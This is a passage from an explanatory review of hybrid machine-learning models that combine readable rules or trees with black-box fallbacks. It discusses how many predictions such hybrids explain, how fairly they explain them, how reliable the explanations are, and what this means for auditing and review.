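The results for chains of trees, which could defer at most 25% of examples, allow a rough version of that comparison. On phishing websites the chains deferred 19% of the test examples. XGBoost trained on the full training data was 88.0% accurate on those and 97.3% accurate overall, so it must have been about 99.5% accurate on the rest. The chains were two points more accurate overall than a single tree that never defers. If all of that gain came from the deferred websites, XGBoost was about 11 points more accurate on them than the tree. The deferred websites were therefore hard for both models but harder for the tree, which is a good reason to defer them.

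For reoffending, by contrast, deferring defendants to the black box did not improve accuracy. The chains deferred 12% of defendants on average, leaving them without an explanation, and were 66.9% accurate, compared with 67.3% for a single tree and 67.6% for XGBoost alone. These differences are smaller than the variation between data splits. When Heile and colleagues lowered the cap on deferral to 10%, the chains they selected deferred nobody.

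This fits their observation that simple models match black boxes mainly on noisy data. When the two models are about equally accurate, there is also little in the training procedure to favor one amount of deferral over another. Across five random splits of the reoffending data, the share of defendants deferred had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, almost as large as the average share. For phishing websites, the standard deviation was about four points.

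### Has the black box overfitted where the tree defers?

Some of the high error on deferred examples may occur because a tree defers where the black box has overfitted, a problem Heile and colleagues warn about.

The following invented tree has two leaves with 100 training examples each and a deferral price of 0.1.

| Leaf | Tree's training errors | Black box's training errors | Cost of deferring | Result | Black box's errors on 100 new examples |
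|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 2 + 10 = 12 | defers | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 12 + 10 = 22 | labels | 12 |

The black box has memorised the examples in leaf 1, so the tree defers there and predicts the labels in leaf 2 itself. If the tree's error rate stays at 20%, the hybrid makes 40 errors on the new examples. Deferring in leaf 2 instead would reduce this to 32.

The mechanism is plausible, but the measured errors don't establish it. Testing it would require comparing the black box's training and test errors on the deferred examples, and the published comparison includes only the test error.

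Two other results suggest that overfitting isn't the main cause. In one experiment, Heile and colleagues trained the chains on each example using predictions from black boxes that had not seen it. These predictions can't benefit from memorisation, so they should lead to better choices about what to defer. But accuracy fell slightly on most datasets, for example from 91.0% to 90.0% on California house prices. However, the chains already used a weighting scheme designed to limit overfitting, so there may have been little overfitting left to correct.

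The final black box trains with extra weight on the deferred region and its surroundings. On ten datasets, its accuracy on deferred examples was statistically indistinguishable from that of an XGBoost model trained on all the data with equal weights. The extra weight should have helped if the XGBoost model had badly overfitted in those regions, so much of the high error probably comes from the examples themselves.

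### Measuring who gets an explanation

When hybrids are about equally accurate, the choice between them still determines which people get a readable reason. Jabbar Zare and colleagues propose two measures of how fairly a hybrid distributes these reasons, one for groups and one for individuals. Neither depends on whether the predictions are correct.

The group measure starts from the share of each group *p* that the rules cover. If *S*<sub>*p*</sub> is the set of people in the group and Ω is the region the rules cover, then

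$$
\text{IC}_p = \frac{|\Omega\cap S_p|}{|S_p|}, \qquad \text{ICD} = \max_p \text{IC}_p - \min_p \text{IC}_p.
$$

Interpretability coverage disparity (ICD) is the difference in coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered groups. Suppose a hybrid covers 80 of 100 people in group A, 25 of 50 in group B and 30 of 50 in group C. Their coverages are 80%, 50% and 60%, so the ICD is 30 percentage points. The overall coverage of 67.5% doesn't show this difference. The ICD doesn't identify the group with the lowest coverage, so an auditor also needs each group's coverage.

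The individual measure compares many hybrids of similar accuracy. Let ICF(*x*) be the share of these hybrids whose rules cover person *x*. The arbitrariness of that person's treatment is

$$
\text{ICA}(x) = 1 - 2\,\bigl|\text{ICF}(x) - \tfrac12\bigr|.
$$

| Hybrids that cover the person, out of 1,000 | ICF | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

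A score of 1 means that an equally good hybrid is as likely to explain the decision as not. A score of 0 means only that the hybrids agree on whether to explain it. The person in the last row has a score of 0 because none of the hybrids explains the decision.

### What happened across thousands of hybrids

Jabbar Zare and colleagues applied these measures to four methods: Hybrid Rule Set, Companion Rule List and both versions of HybridCORELS. They used records of Florida defendants, census incomes and employment, and compared groups by age, gender and race. The black box was always a random forest.

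For each method, the researchers trained 10,010 hybrids across ten coverage settings. Each setting had one reference hybrid trained on the original training data and 1,000 trained on random resamples of it. They removed duplicates, sorted the remaining hybrids into four bins by coverage, and kept those whose training accuracy was within a small tolerance, usually 1%, of a reference hybrid in the same bin. They then measured coverage gaps and arbitrariness on test data.

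The rules' coverage differed widely between groups in nearly all the settings. In several, the gap was close to 1.0, which means the rules covered almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another.

The four-line reoffending hybrid described earlier shows how easily this can happen. All three of its rules apply only to people aged 24 or older, so the random forest makes the prediction for everyone younger. No one has to intend this, because age helps predict reoffending and the search found short, accurate rules that use it.

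Coverage gaps can also arise when no rule mentions the group. On the defendants' records, hybrids trained with Hybrid Rule Set generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of Caucasian defendants or the remaining group, at every level of coverage. Jabbar Zare and colleagues suggest that correlations between the features, the outcomes and group membership may be the cause, but leave the question for future work. If deferral adds as little accuracy here as it did for the chains of trees, the deferred defendants lose an explanation for little benefit.

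### Why do the gaps peak at middle coverage?

Gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between 25% and 75% of people. Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested this by comparing neighbouring bins for each combination of method, dataset and sensitive attribute. Their percentages correspond to a significant rise followed by a fall or levelling-off in 29 of 36 combinations with a 1% tolerance, and in 34 of 36 with a 5% tolerance.

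The significance tests are weaker evidence than these counts suggest. The hybrids are trained on resamples of the same data, and researchers can train as many as they like. With enough hybrids, even a small difference between bins will be significant.

Arithmetic also produces part of the peak, because overall coverage limits the gap. With two groups of equal size and 10% overall coverage, the gap can be at most 20 percentage points, when the rules cover a fifth of one group and none of the other. At 50% coverage it can reach 100 points. The limit is looser for small groups, since rules that cover 90% of all people could still miss everyone in a group that makes up the other 10%. A middle level of coverage allows a large gap but does not guarantee one, because the rules could cover half of each group.

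Arbitrariness was also highest at middle coverage for all four methods. Coverage limits arbitrariness in a similar way. ICF averaged over all people equals the average coverage of the hybrids, so if average coverage is 10%, average arbitrariness cannot exceed 0.2.

The bins may also inflate arbitrariness. Hybrids in the same bin can have different coverage, for example 30% and 45%. If the larger region contains the smaller one, people who are only in the larger region get an explanation from one hybrid but not the other. This raises their arbitrariness scores even though both hybrids cover people in the same order. Comparing only hybrids with nearly equal coverage would remove this effect.

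### Closing the gap between groups

Jabbar Zare and colleagues reduced the gaps by adding one condition to HybridCORELS and leaving the rest of the search unchanged. Whenever the search finds a better rule list, it checks the coverage gap on the training data and discards the list if the gap exceeds a chosen maximum. A valid list always exists, because a single rule that gives everyone the majority label covers everyone and has no gap.

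With the maximum set at five percentage points, the typical and largest gaps on test data both fell substantially for age, gender and race. Accuracy changed little, sometimes rising slightly, and the rule lists needed at most a few more rules. For gender on the defendants' records, accuracy stayed almost constant even with the maximum set at one percentage point.

The small loss of accuracy makes sense if many rule lists are about equally accurate. If two lists are tied for accuracy but one has a gap of 30 points and the other a gap of four, choosing the second loses no accuracy. An ordinary search doesn't favor the second list because its objective doesn't include the gap.

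The condition often made the predictions more even as well. Among hybrids with the highest coverage, tightening the maximum gap for gender from 25 points to five had two effects in the version of HybridCORELS that trains the black box first:

- The average difference in true positive rates (the share of people who did reoffend whom the model had flagged) fell from about 0.25 to 0.18.
- The average difference in the share of people flagged fell from about 0.22 to 0.16.

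The improvement was smaller or inconsistent in other settings. Equal coverage also doesn't guarantee equally accurate decisions. If the rules are less accurate than the black box for some group, using them for more of its members explains more of the decisions but also produces more mistakes. An auditor would need to check accuracy within each group as well as overall.

The condition applies to one attribute at a time, so it can hold even when coverage differs between combinations of attributes. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and the rules cover only Black women and white men. Coverage is then 50% for each race and each gender, so both gaps are zero, but Black men and white women never get an explanation. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave combinations for future work because their number grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

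### Equal shares can still be arbitrary

Arbitrariness for individuals barely changed when the researchers limited the gap between groups in the share of people who get an explanation. That limit doesn't affect which people in each group get one. Two hybrids can each cover 60% of women and 60% of men but choose different people.

This problem is harder to fix during training. A search can calculate the coverage gap of any single rule list, but arbitrariness is a property of a whole collection of hybrids, so a search that evaluates one list at a time cannot measure it. Jabbar Zare and colleagues suggest borrowing from methods that make decision trees less sensitive to small changes in the training data. They also want to learn which characteristics make a person more likely to be treated arbitrarily.

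Being deferred could also put a person's privacy at risk. A deferred person's data passes through both the rules and the black box, and Jabbar Zare and colleagues point out that an attacker could try to extract private information from either. A group that is deferred more often may bear more of this risk, but the researchers have not tested this.

The experiments covered only rule-based hybrids for tabular data, so they don't show how stable the neural gates in "route, interpret, repeat" are. Ghosh and colleagues trained their models with five random seeds and found that the experts' accuracy on birds and animals had a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points. But the rule-based hybrids had stable accuracy and unstable routing, so stable accuracy doesn't show that the gates are stable. Comparing which photographs go to the residual network under each seed would test this.

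## How much does the explanation of a covered example tell its reader?

The path through a rule list or decision tree determines the label of every input that follows it, but a rule from "route, interpret, repeat" doesn't, because the label also depends on a neural gate and on concepts the rule leaves out. In both designs a neural network predicts the concepts, so an explanation can describe the model correctly while misstating which concepts are present in the input. Coverage counts all these explanations equally.

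### When does an explanation fix the label?

Frost and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if every input that satisfies it gets the same label. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) is above 20%. If that explanation is sufficient, the bank refuses everyone above 20%, and the applicant knows which condition has to change. The explanation "Your credit utilisation is exactly 34.12%" could also be sufficient, but it applies to almost nobody and doesn't help anyone plan.

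Explanations fitted to a black box afterwards usually lack this property. In another example from Frost and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected applicant that a salary of 15,000 was too low, but gives the loan to someone with a salary of 10,000.

For a decision list, a sufficient explanation has to include the earlier conditions that failed. In the ten-photograph example, rule 2 labels a bird "other" if it has a hooked bill. A bird with a hooked bill, grey legs and a solid belly fits rule 2, but rule 1 has already labelled it "warbler". The full explanation for a bird labelled by rule 2 is therefore "a hooked bill, and not both grey legs and a solid belly". Frost and colleagues point out that explanations are simpler when only one outcome needs explaining. If every rule in a list leads to refusal, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and any single rule that an applicant fits is a sufficient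 explanation.

Schwartz and colleagues note that the path through a tree is a sufficient explanation on its own, because it determines both whether to defer and what to predict. Wang and Lin require the same of the interpretable part of their hybrids.

Frost and colleagues compared eight methods and found that only their own and Wang and Lin's give sufficient explanations. That seems too harsh on Ferry and colleagues. Their general definition allows any gate, but their HybridCORELS uses the rules themselves as the gate, so the full path through one of its lists is also a sufficient explanation. The finding is fairer for Companion Rule List, where the user may choose the rule or the black box for each input, so two people who fit the same rule can get different labels.

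### Three birds that fit the same rule

In MoIE, the gate is separate from the rules, so birds that fit the same rule can take different routes. An invented case shows how this happens. Expert 1 labels a bird "warbler" if it has grey legs and a solid belly, and ignores all other concepts. Its gate depends on a third concept, a streaked back, with score *s*:

$$
\pi_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-5s)}}.
$$

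The gate value reaches the 0.5 threshold only when *s* is at most 0.4.

| Photograph | Grey legs | Solid belly | Streaked back | Gate value | Labelled by | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | expert 1 | warbler |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.18 | residual network | other |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.44 | residual network | other |

All three birds satisfy the rule, and expert 1 would have labelled all three "warbler". Adding "no streaked back" to the rule separates A from B but not from C, because a score of 0.45 also counts as absent. A and C have identical yes-or-no descriptions, so no rule written in yes-or-no concepts can separate them.

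A real gate is harder to describe, because it can use up to 108 concept scores for the bird photographs, and a photograph reaches expert 6 only after five other gates have passed it on. A full list of a photograph's scores would be a sufficient explanation, since any photograph with exactly the same scores would go to the same expert and get the same label, but the list would help the reader as little as "exactly 34.12%" does.

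There is still good reason to use a neural gate, because the inputs that an expert handles well may not form a region that a few conditions can describe. Ismail and colleagues' sales forecasts, for example, were much less accurate with a linear gate. Ghosh and colleagues don't compare their gate with a readable one, so the size of the benefit in MoIE is unknown.

MoIE's gate also takes only concept scores as input, so a person can lower the score for "streaked back" in photograph B and see the gate send the bird to expert 1. This isn't possible when the gate works directly from the image, as in De Santis and colleagues' mixture. An auditor could also train a small decision tree to imitate the gate, but if the tree imitated it accurately, the designer might as well use the tree as the gate.

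### Do the extracted rules match the expert?

Even if the gate accepted every bird, a rule could still mislead, because the expert doesn't use the rule to compute its label. For the photograph being explained, Ghosh and colleagues' search checks that the expert gives the same label when the concepts outside the rule are set to zero. It doesn't check other photographs that fit the rule, so the expert might label them differently.

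Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that an expert adds up

$$
2\,(\text{grey legs}) + 1.9\,(\text{solid belly}) - 1.8\,(\text{eye ring}) - 2
$$

and answers "warbler" if the total is positive.

| Photograph | Grey legs | Solid belly | Eye ring | Total | Expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.14 | warbler |
| E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.30 | other |
| F | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.3 | −0.45 | other |

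For photograph D, grey legs alone give a total of −0.2, so the search adds the solid belly. This raises the total to 1.32, which restores the label "warbler", and the search stops. The resulting rule is "grey legs and a solid belly". Photographs E and F also fit this rule, but the same expert labels them "other". E has an eye ring, which the rule doesn't mention. F has the same yes-or-no description as D but lower scores for the legs and belly.

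Barbiero and colleagues, who designed this type of expert, acknowledge that different inputs can get the same description, as when the score pairs (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become "absent, present". They suggest splitting a concept into finer ones when this causes problems.

They also measured fidelity, the share of predictions on new data where the extracted formulas and the network agree. They measured consistency too, which is how similar the concepts in the formulas were across five training runs on different parts of the data.

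| Task | Fidelity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Will an intensive-care patient recover? | 79.1% | 28.8% |
| Is a country an electoral democracy? | 90.9% | 46.3% |
| Is a handwritten digit odd or even? | 99.6% | 100% |
| Which of 200 species is a bird? | 99.9% | 35.5% |

For about one intensive-care patient in five, the formula and the network disagree. The reported agreement for birds is much higher, at 99.86%, but it may overstate how well the formulas match the network. Each species has its own yes-or-no formula and accounts for about one photograph in 200, so a formula that always answered "no" would agree with the network about 99.5% of the time. If the 99.86% is an average over the 200 formulas, there are 0.28 disagreements per photograph on average, and up to 28% of photographs could have at least one.

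The low consistency for birds means that retraining the network on slightly different data can change the explanations for its predictions. Decision trees were even less consistent for birds, at 21.5%, so the problem isn't limited to extracted rules.

These fidelity figures can't be carried over to MoIE, which extracts rules one photograph at a time and adds gates. Ghosh and colleagues report no fidelity figure for it. For each rule, a useful figure would be the share of all test photographs fitting the rule that the complete hybrid gives the rule's label. This would reflect disagreements caused by the gate as well as the expert.

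### What else can a concept score contain?

An explanation in terms of grey legs is worth little if the "grey legs" score is partly a code for the species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage, which it calls task leakage, as

$$
I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y),
$$

where *C*<sub>*i*</sub> is the true concept, *Ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's version of it, *Y* is the label, and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a network gives the legs of warblers a score of 0.91 and the legs of sparrows 0.97. Both scores mean "grey", but a label predictor can tell the species apart by checking whether the score is above 0.94.

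Soft concepts leave more room for such codes than hard concepts do. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding the scores to "present" or "absent" as an ad hoc way to limit the information that gets through.

With enough soft scores, a model can separate the classes even if the concepts are meaningless. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves this for classes that a linear model can separate using an image embedding of *d* numbers. If random directions in the embedding replace the concepts, a number of them proportional to *d* is enough to keep the classes separable with high probability. Splitting the decision into a hierarchy with *m* decision points makes this harder, because each point needs its own set of random concepts, so the total grows in proportion to *m* × *d*. The result doesn't show that MoIE's bird experts could work with meaningless concepts,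 because they have at most 108 scores, far fewer than the 2,048 numbers in the ResNet-101 embedding.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by training models with shuffled concept labels. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance. The hard concept bottleneck model stayed at or near chance on two sets of everyday photographs. A "label-free" model, which doesn't need human concept labels, was almost as accurate as with the true labels. Replacing all the concept scores with the correct values sharply lowered the label-free model's accuracy but raised the hard model's. The label-free model evidently used information in the scores other than their stated meaning.

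A low leakage score is not always reassuring, because the label may hardly depend on the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and an energy-based one scored only 0.002. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicts the label from the image and hardly uses the concepts.

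### Hard concepts, soft concepts and the claimed coverage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that hard concepts are attractive because researchers regard them as free of leakage and easier to correct by hand. However, rounding can discard useful detail, as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes. Scores of 0.49 and 0.01 both become "absent", so the label predictor can't treat the first as doubtful. It also can't recover from a wrong answer unless a person corrects enough concepts.

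Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons with other models are mixed on how much predictive performance the hybrid loses. They use accuracy for birds and animals and AUROC for effusion on chest x-rays.

| Concept bottleneck model | Birds | Animals | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft concepts | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Hard concepts, predicted separately | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Hard concepts, each prediction using earlier ones | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

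Hard concepts score four to eight points lower on animals and x-rays but much higher on birds. Rounding a given set of concept scores can only remove information, so the bird result must come from other differences between the models.

Hard concepts can still carry information that isn't visible in the picture. A network trained on Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels can recognise a species from its beak and then predict "grey legs" even when a branch hides the legs. That prediction partly reflects which species the network has recognised. Rounding alone can't prevent this, because a few yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a species. If the concept network behind Schwartz and colleagues' tree was trained on the majority-vote labels, some of the tree's questions may be answered in this way.

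MoIE's published 90% coverage for birds counts photographs that experts labelled from soft scores, and Ghosh and colleagues report no test for leakage, so the figure may overstate how many labels the yes-or-no concepts explain. One could round the scores, run the gates and experts again, and count the labels that stay the same. If a fifth of the covered labels changed, the yes-or-no concepts would account for 72% of the photographs. Some of those changes would come from lost information about uncertainty, so 72% would be a cautious estimate.

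The tree's 57% coverage needs a different correction, for wrongly predicted concepts. Suppose the network answers each question correctly 97% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and every path has eight questions. Then 0.97<sup>8</sup>, or 78%, of the paths would describe the bird correctly throughout, and correct descriptions would cover about 45% of all photographs. The explanations for the other covered photographs would still be sufficient, because any bird with the same *predicted* answers would get the same label. But a birdwatcher looking at the actual bird couldn't use them to work out the label.

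### How much does a person have to read?

Barbiero and colleagues estimate that a layperson can handle an explanation of at most about nine terms. They take this figure from psychological research on short-term memory, not from tests with their own rules. By that standard, a path with at most eight questions is short enough, but many of MoIE's explanations are too long.

| Images and original network | Class | Average concepts per explanation |
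|---|---|---|
| Birds, transformer | white pelican | 14 (expert 1) |
| Birds, transformer | Arctic tern | 25 (expert 2), 58 (expert 6) |
| Birds, transformer | white-throated sparrow | about 65 (expert 5) |
| Birds, ResNet-101 | golden-winged warbler | about 85 (expert 1) |
| Animals, transformer | weasel | 3 (expert 6) |
| Animals, ResNet-101 | weasel | about 80 (expert 1) |

Ghosh and colleagues also give a summary figure of 25 concepts for the transformer's sixth bird expert, but the same expert needs more than twice as many for an Arctic tern. The summary figure is probably an average over species, and it doesn't show how long the longest explanations are.

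A longer rule is more likely to be sufficient for the label, but it is also closer to a list of everything the model detected. Few birds will fit a rule with 85 conditions, so there are fewer chances for two birds that fit it to get different labels.

Reading the whole model is a much larger task than reading one explanation. A tree with eight levels can have 255 questions. With six experts and 200 species, MoIE can have 1,200 separate class rules, and a person who read them all still wouldn't know how the gates divide up the photographs. In a decision list, the amount to read for one explanation depends on how far down the list the example goes. Frost and colleagues' longest list, for home-equity credit, has 28 rules with up to two conditions each. An applicant covered by the first rule needs to read at most two conditions, but one who reaches the last rule may need to read as many as 56.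 The amount also grows along a chain of trees, because an example that the fourth tree labels has already followed a path through each of the first three.

### What user studies have measured

*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020), which introduces Companion Rule List, reports a survey of 154 people, mostly computer science and business students. Each answered 12 questions about predictions of income, credit risk or reoffending, choosing between a rule and a black box after seeing the rule and the estimated accuracy of both. About 80% accepted the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms, for example 76.8% against 80%. At a loss of 5%, about another fifth of the participants switched to the black box, but at least 30% still preferred the rule when it was 25% less accurate.

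This is evidence that many people want a readable reason, but they could choose a rule without understanding it. That matters for one of Pan and colleagues' lists, where the first rule predicts that a child will not become delinquent if the child's friends have never broken into a vehicle or building and someone *has* attacked the child with a weapon. The rule covers 83.7% of the children, and it is hard to believe that so many had been attacked, so the answers to that question may be coded backwards. The rule is short and about as accurate as the black box, but a reader who took it literally would learn something false.

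Swamy and colleagues asked 56 teachers to compare explanations that could help them plan support for struggling students. The teachers preferred InterpretCC's explanations, which list the few features its gate selected, to those from other interpretable models, and rated them more useful, concise, trustworthy and easier to act on. But these explanations don't show how the features affected the prediction, so the teachers may have preferred them partly because they contain less. The ratings also don't measure whether the teachers understood what they read.

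A comprehension test would give people an explanation and ask them to predict the model's label for a new case. For hybrids, the new cases should include inputs that fit the explanation but go to another component. A person who perfectly understood the rule for photograph A would still get photographs B and C wrong.

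## Can partial coverage support trust or oversight?

Partial coverage is most useful for checking rules before deployment and for explaining the decisions the rules make. It is less useful for finding mistakes, because the covered cases can be so numerous that they contain most of the errors. It also can't satisfy a legal duty to give reasons to everyone, including people whose cases went to the black box.

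| Use | What 90% coverage adds | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Checking rules before deployment | people can read the logic behind nine decisions in ten | testing the black box on the rest |
| Finding a shortcut | a cue on the concept list can show up in a rule | cues that only the black box uses |
| Correcting concepts at run time | a correction can change a covered label | the residual network doesn't use the corrected scores |
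| Sending deferred cases to people | a ready-made group with more errors per case | most of the errors |
| Explaining a decision to the person affected | a reason for most people | a reason for everyone else |

### The optimistic case and the sceptical one

Ferry and colleagues argue that higher coverage lets people understand "and possibly certify" more predictions. With a rule list, the black box's decisions also fall in a known region, so testers know where to concentrate. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) add that interpretable models make debugging and error detection easier, while explanations produced after the fact can be misleading or unstable.

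If the black box handles the rare cases where errors do the most harm, 90% coverage could leave most of the risk unexplained. Coverage may also fall below the level measured during development once the inputs change. People who see a clear reason for most decisions may also trust the rest more than they should.

### Checking the rules before deployment

A doctor who reads a rule list can object to a rule that makes no medical sense before it affects a patient. That review remains valid when the black box changes, as long as the rules stay the same and determine which cases are deferred. A new black box then can't change any covered label, so its owner only has to retest the deferred cases.

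Trees also let a tester list the situations in which the black box decides. Heile and colleagues show a chain of two trees for the bike-rental data. Two leaves of the first tree pass examples to the second, and three leaves of the second pass them to XGBoost, so at most six combinations of conditions lead to XGBoost. Some combinations may be impossible, for example if the first tree requires an age of 20 or less and the second an age above 25. The training procedure discards these, and a tester can collect new examples for each combination that remains.

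A small deferred region also allows a shorter black box. If everyone in the region is 20 or younger, a branch of XGBoost for people over 25 never applies, so removing it changes no predictions there. Heile and colleagues compress the black box this way. They also allow a single decision tree as the fallback, in which case people can read the deferred decisions too.

MoIE, the set of experts from "route, interpret, repeat", is less useful to a tester. Its neural gates determine which images to defer, and nobody can describe the deferred region with a short list of conditions. Testers can still collect images that the gates have deferred, but they can't tell from the rules which future images the gates will defer.

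Certifying a model means proving that it has some property for every possible input. A proof about the rules may not hold for the whole hybrid. Suppose a lender wants a guarantee that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, and uses these invented rules:

| Applicant | Decision |
|---|---|
| income below 20,000 | refuse |
| income from 20,000 to 50,000, no missed payments | approve |
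| anyone else | black box |

The guarantee holds among applicants the rules cover. But the rules approve an applicant with no missed payments and an income of 49,000, while the same applicant with an income of 51,000 goes to the black box, which may refuse. To certify the hybrid, the lender would also have to prove something about the black box.

Such a proof is sometimes possible without a readable model. Vidal and Ferry review methods that use mathematical solvers to verify properties of trained models, such as whether a small change to an input can alter the prediction. These problems are hard in general, but solvers for one common type have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

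Without evidence about the black box, good rules give only a weak guarantee for the whole system. If the rules cover 90% of inputs and err on at most 2% of those, the hybrid's error rate could still be as high as 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%, because the black box could be wrong on all of the remaining 10%.

### Shortcuts and corrected concepts

In the Waterbirds experiment, the experts' rules exposed a background cue because "forest" was on the concept list. A cue missing from the list may be harder to find than 90% coverage suggests. For example, a skin-lesion network might learn to predict "malignant" whenever a photograph contains a ruler, although "ruler" is not a listed concept. It would be hard for the experts to imitate those predictions from the listed concepts, so the gates would tend to pass the photographs to the residual network. The shortcut would then operate mainly in that network,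 which has no rules to read.

An auditor who looked only at the rules would miss the ruler shortcut. Inspecting the deferred photographs might reveal it, and the hybrid at least gives the auditor a smaller set to inspect. This works only if the rulers are concentrated in that set. If rulers appear alongside a listed concept such as irregular streaks, the experts could reproduce the shortcut under that concept's name.

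Correcting a concept at run time has a similar limit. The residual network works from the image embedding, so changing a concept score can't directly change the label the network predicts. But the gates use the scores, so a correction can send the photograph to a different component.

Correcting a concept score can remove the explanation, as the earlier gate that depended on a streaked back shows. It sent a bird with a streak score of 0.1 to expert 1, which labelled it "warbler". A birdwatcher who notices faint streaks might raise the score to 0.7. The gate value then falls from 0.82 to 0.18, and the photograph goes to the residual network, which doesn't explain its label. Correction software would need to show when this happens, since otherwise the user might think that the new label follows from the corrected concepts.

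### Reviewing the deferred cases

Suppose a hybrid makes 10,000 decisions and people review every one that it defers. The accuracies below come from Ghosh and colleagues' bird experiment with ResNet-101, where the experts scored 86% and the residual network scored about 66% (inferred from the published totals).

| | Covered | Deferred | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
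| Accuracy | 86% | 66% | 84% |
| Errors | 1,260 | 340 | 1,600 |

The prediction for a deferred case is more than twice as likely to be wrong as the prediction for a covered one. Reviewing the 1,000 deferred cases would find 340 errors, while reviewing 1,000 cases chosen at random would find about 160, so the deferred cases are a better use of reviewers' time. But they contain only 21% of the 1,600 errors. To find half of all the errors, reviewers would have to check every deferred case and about 3,300 randomly chosen covered ones.

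In this example, even a perfect review of the deferred cases would leave 1,260 errors, slightly more than the 1,200 or so that the original black box, with 88% accuracy, would make without review. But the organisation would gain readable reasons for 9,000 decisions, which may be worth the reviewers' time.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. If they are right on 90% of the deferred cases, 100 errors remain among those cases, so the review removes 240 errors, or 15% of the total. If the cases are hard for people too and the reviewers are right on only 66% of them, the number of errors doesn't fall.

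The 66% figure is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues measured 82.5% accuracy for the last network head on the photographs left to it. At that accuracy, the deferred cases would contain only 175 errors, 12% of the total, and would be only slightly more likely to be wrong than the covered ones.

### When some errors cost more

Counting errors treats them all alike. Suppose instead that an error on a covered case costs one unit and an error on a deferred case costs *k* units. The share of the total cost that a perfect review of deferred cases can remove is

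$$
\frac{340k}{1260+340k}.
$$

| Cost of a deferred error, *k* | Share of total cost in deferred cases | Average cost per deferred case | Average cost per covered case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 3.7 | 50% | 1.26 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 73% | 3.40 | 0.14 |

If a deferred error does ten times as much harm as a covered one (*k* = 10), reviewing the deferred tenth of decisions can prevent almost three quarters of the harm. This assumption would fit a hospital whose rules handle routine patients and whose black box handles rare emergencies. If *k* is below about 0.41, reviewers should check covered cases first, even though each is less likely to be wrong.

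Rare, high-stakes cases can go to the interpretable experts instead of the black box. On chest x-rays, the early experts tended to take all the images that showed the disease before Ghosh and colleagues set a separate coverage target for each class. With that split, any missed diseases would have been among the covered cases. A designer therefore has to measure where the most harmful errors occur, which for a medical hybrid means counting missed diseases and false alarms separately for each component.

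Some covered errors may be easier to fix by editing the rules than by correcting them one at a time. Suppose one rule covers 500 people and mislabels 150 of them. Deleting the rule sends all 500 to the black box. If the black box mislabels 60 of them, the deletion reduces errors by 90 but lowers coverage by five percentage points. Reviewers can find such a rule only if they check some covered cases too. A random sample of 200 covered cases would contain about 28 errors and would be large enough to estimate the covered error rate to within about five percentage points.

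An organisation that only wants to find errors should also try ranking a black box's predictions by confidence and reviewing the least confident ones, which is simpler and might find more than 340 errors in 1,000 cases. A hybrid decides which cases to defer partly by what the readable model can express, so those cases aren't necessarily the best ones to review.

### Does coverage hold when the inputs change?

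Coverage depends on both the model and the population of inputs. Ferry and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the true coverage exactly, because the full distribution of inputs is unknown. People can only count how many inputs in a sample fall inside the covered region. If the population changes, that count can change even if the rules stay the same.

Suppose the rules cover 98% of routine cases and 18% of unusual ones.

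| Share of unusual cases | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90% |
| 30% | 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 18% = 74% |

If unusual cases rise from 10% to 30%, the black box handles 2,600 of every 10,000 decisions instead of 1,000. A team that had planned to review every deferred case would need far more reviewers.

A fall in coverage is easy to notice, because counting deferrals doesn't require knowing the right answers. With 1,000 recent inputs and true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage will usually be within two percentage points of the true value. But monitoring coverage can miss a change in how the features relate to the outcome, because inputs can keep satisfying the same rules while the rules' predictions get worse.

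In Ghosh and colleagues' skin-lesion experiments, coverage rose from 90% on HAM10000 to 94% on the transfer collection, SIIM-ISIC, while the experts' AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Someone who monitored only coverage would have missed the decline. The result may not apply to a hybrid whose gates stay fixed, because refitting the gates to the new photographs would let the designers restore coverage. Ghosh and colleagues did retrain the gates when they transferred x-ray experts from Boston to Stanford.

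The main experiments on rule and tree hybrids take their training and test examples from the same datasets, so they show that coverage carries over to similar examples, but not what happens when a hospital buys a new scanner or a lender enters a new market. A simple test would be to train a hybrid on one year's records, run it unchanged on later years, and report coverage and each component's accuracy for each year.

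### Does a visible explanation make people trust the rest?

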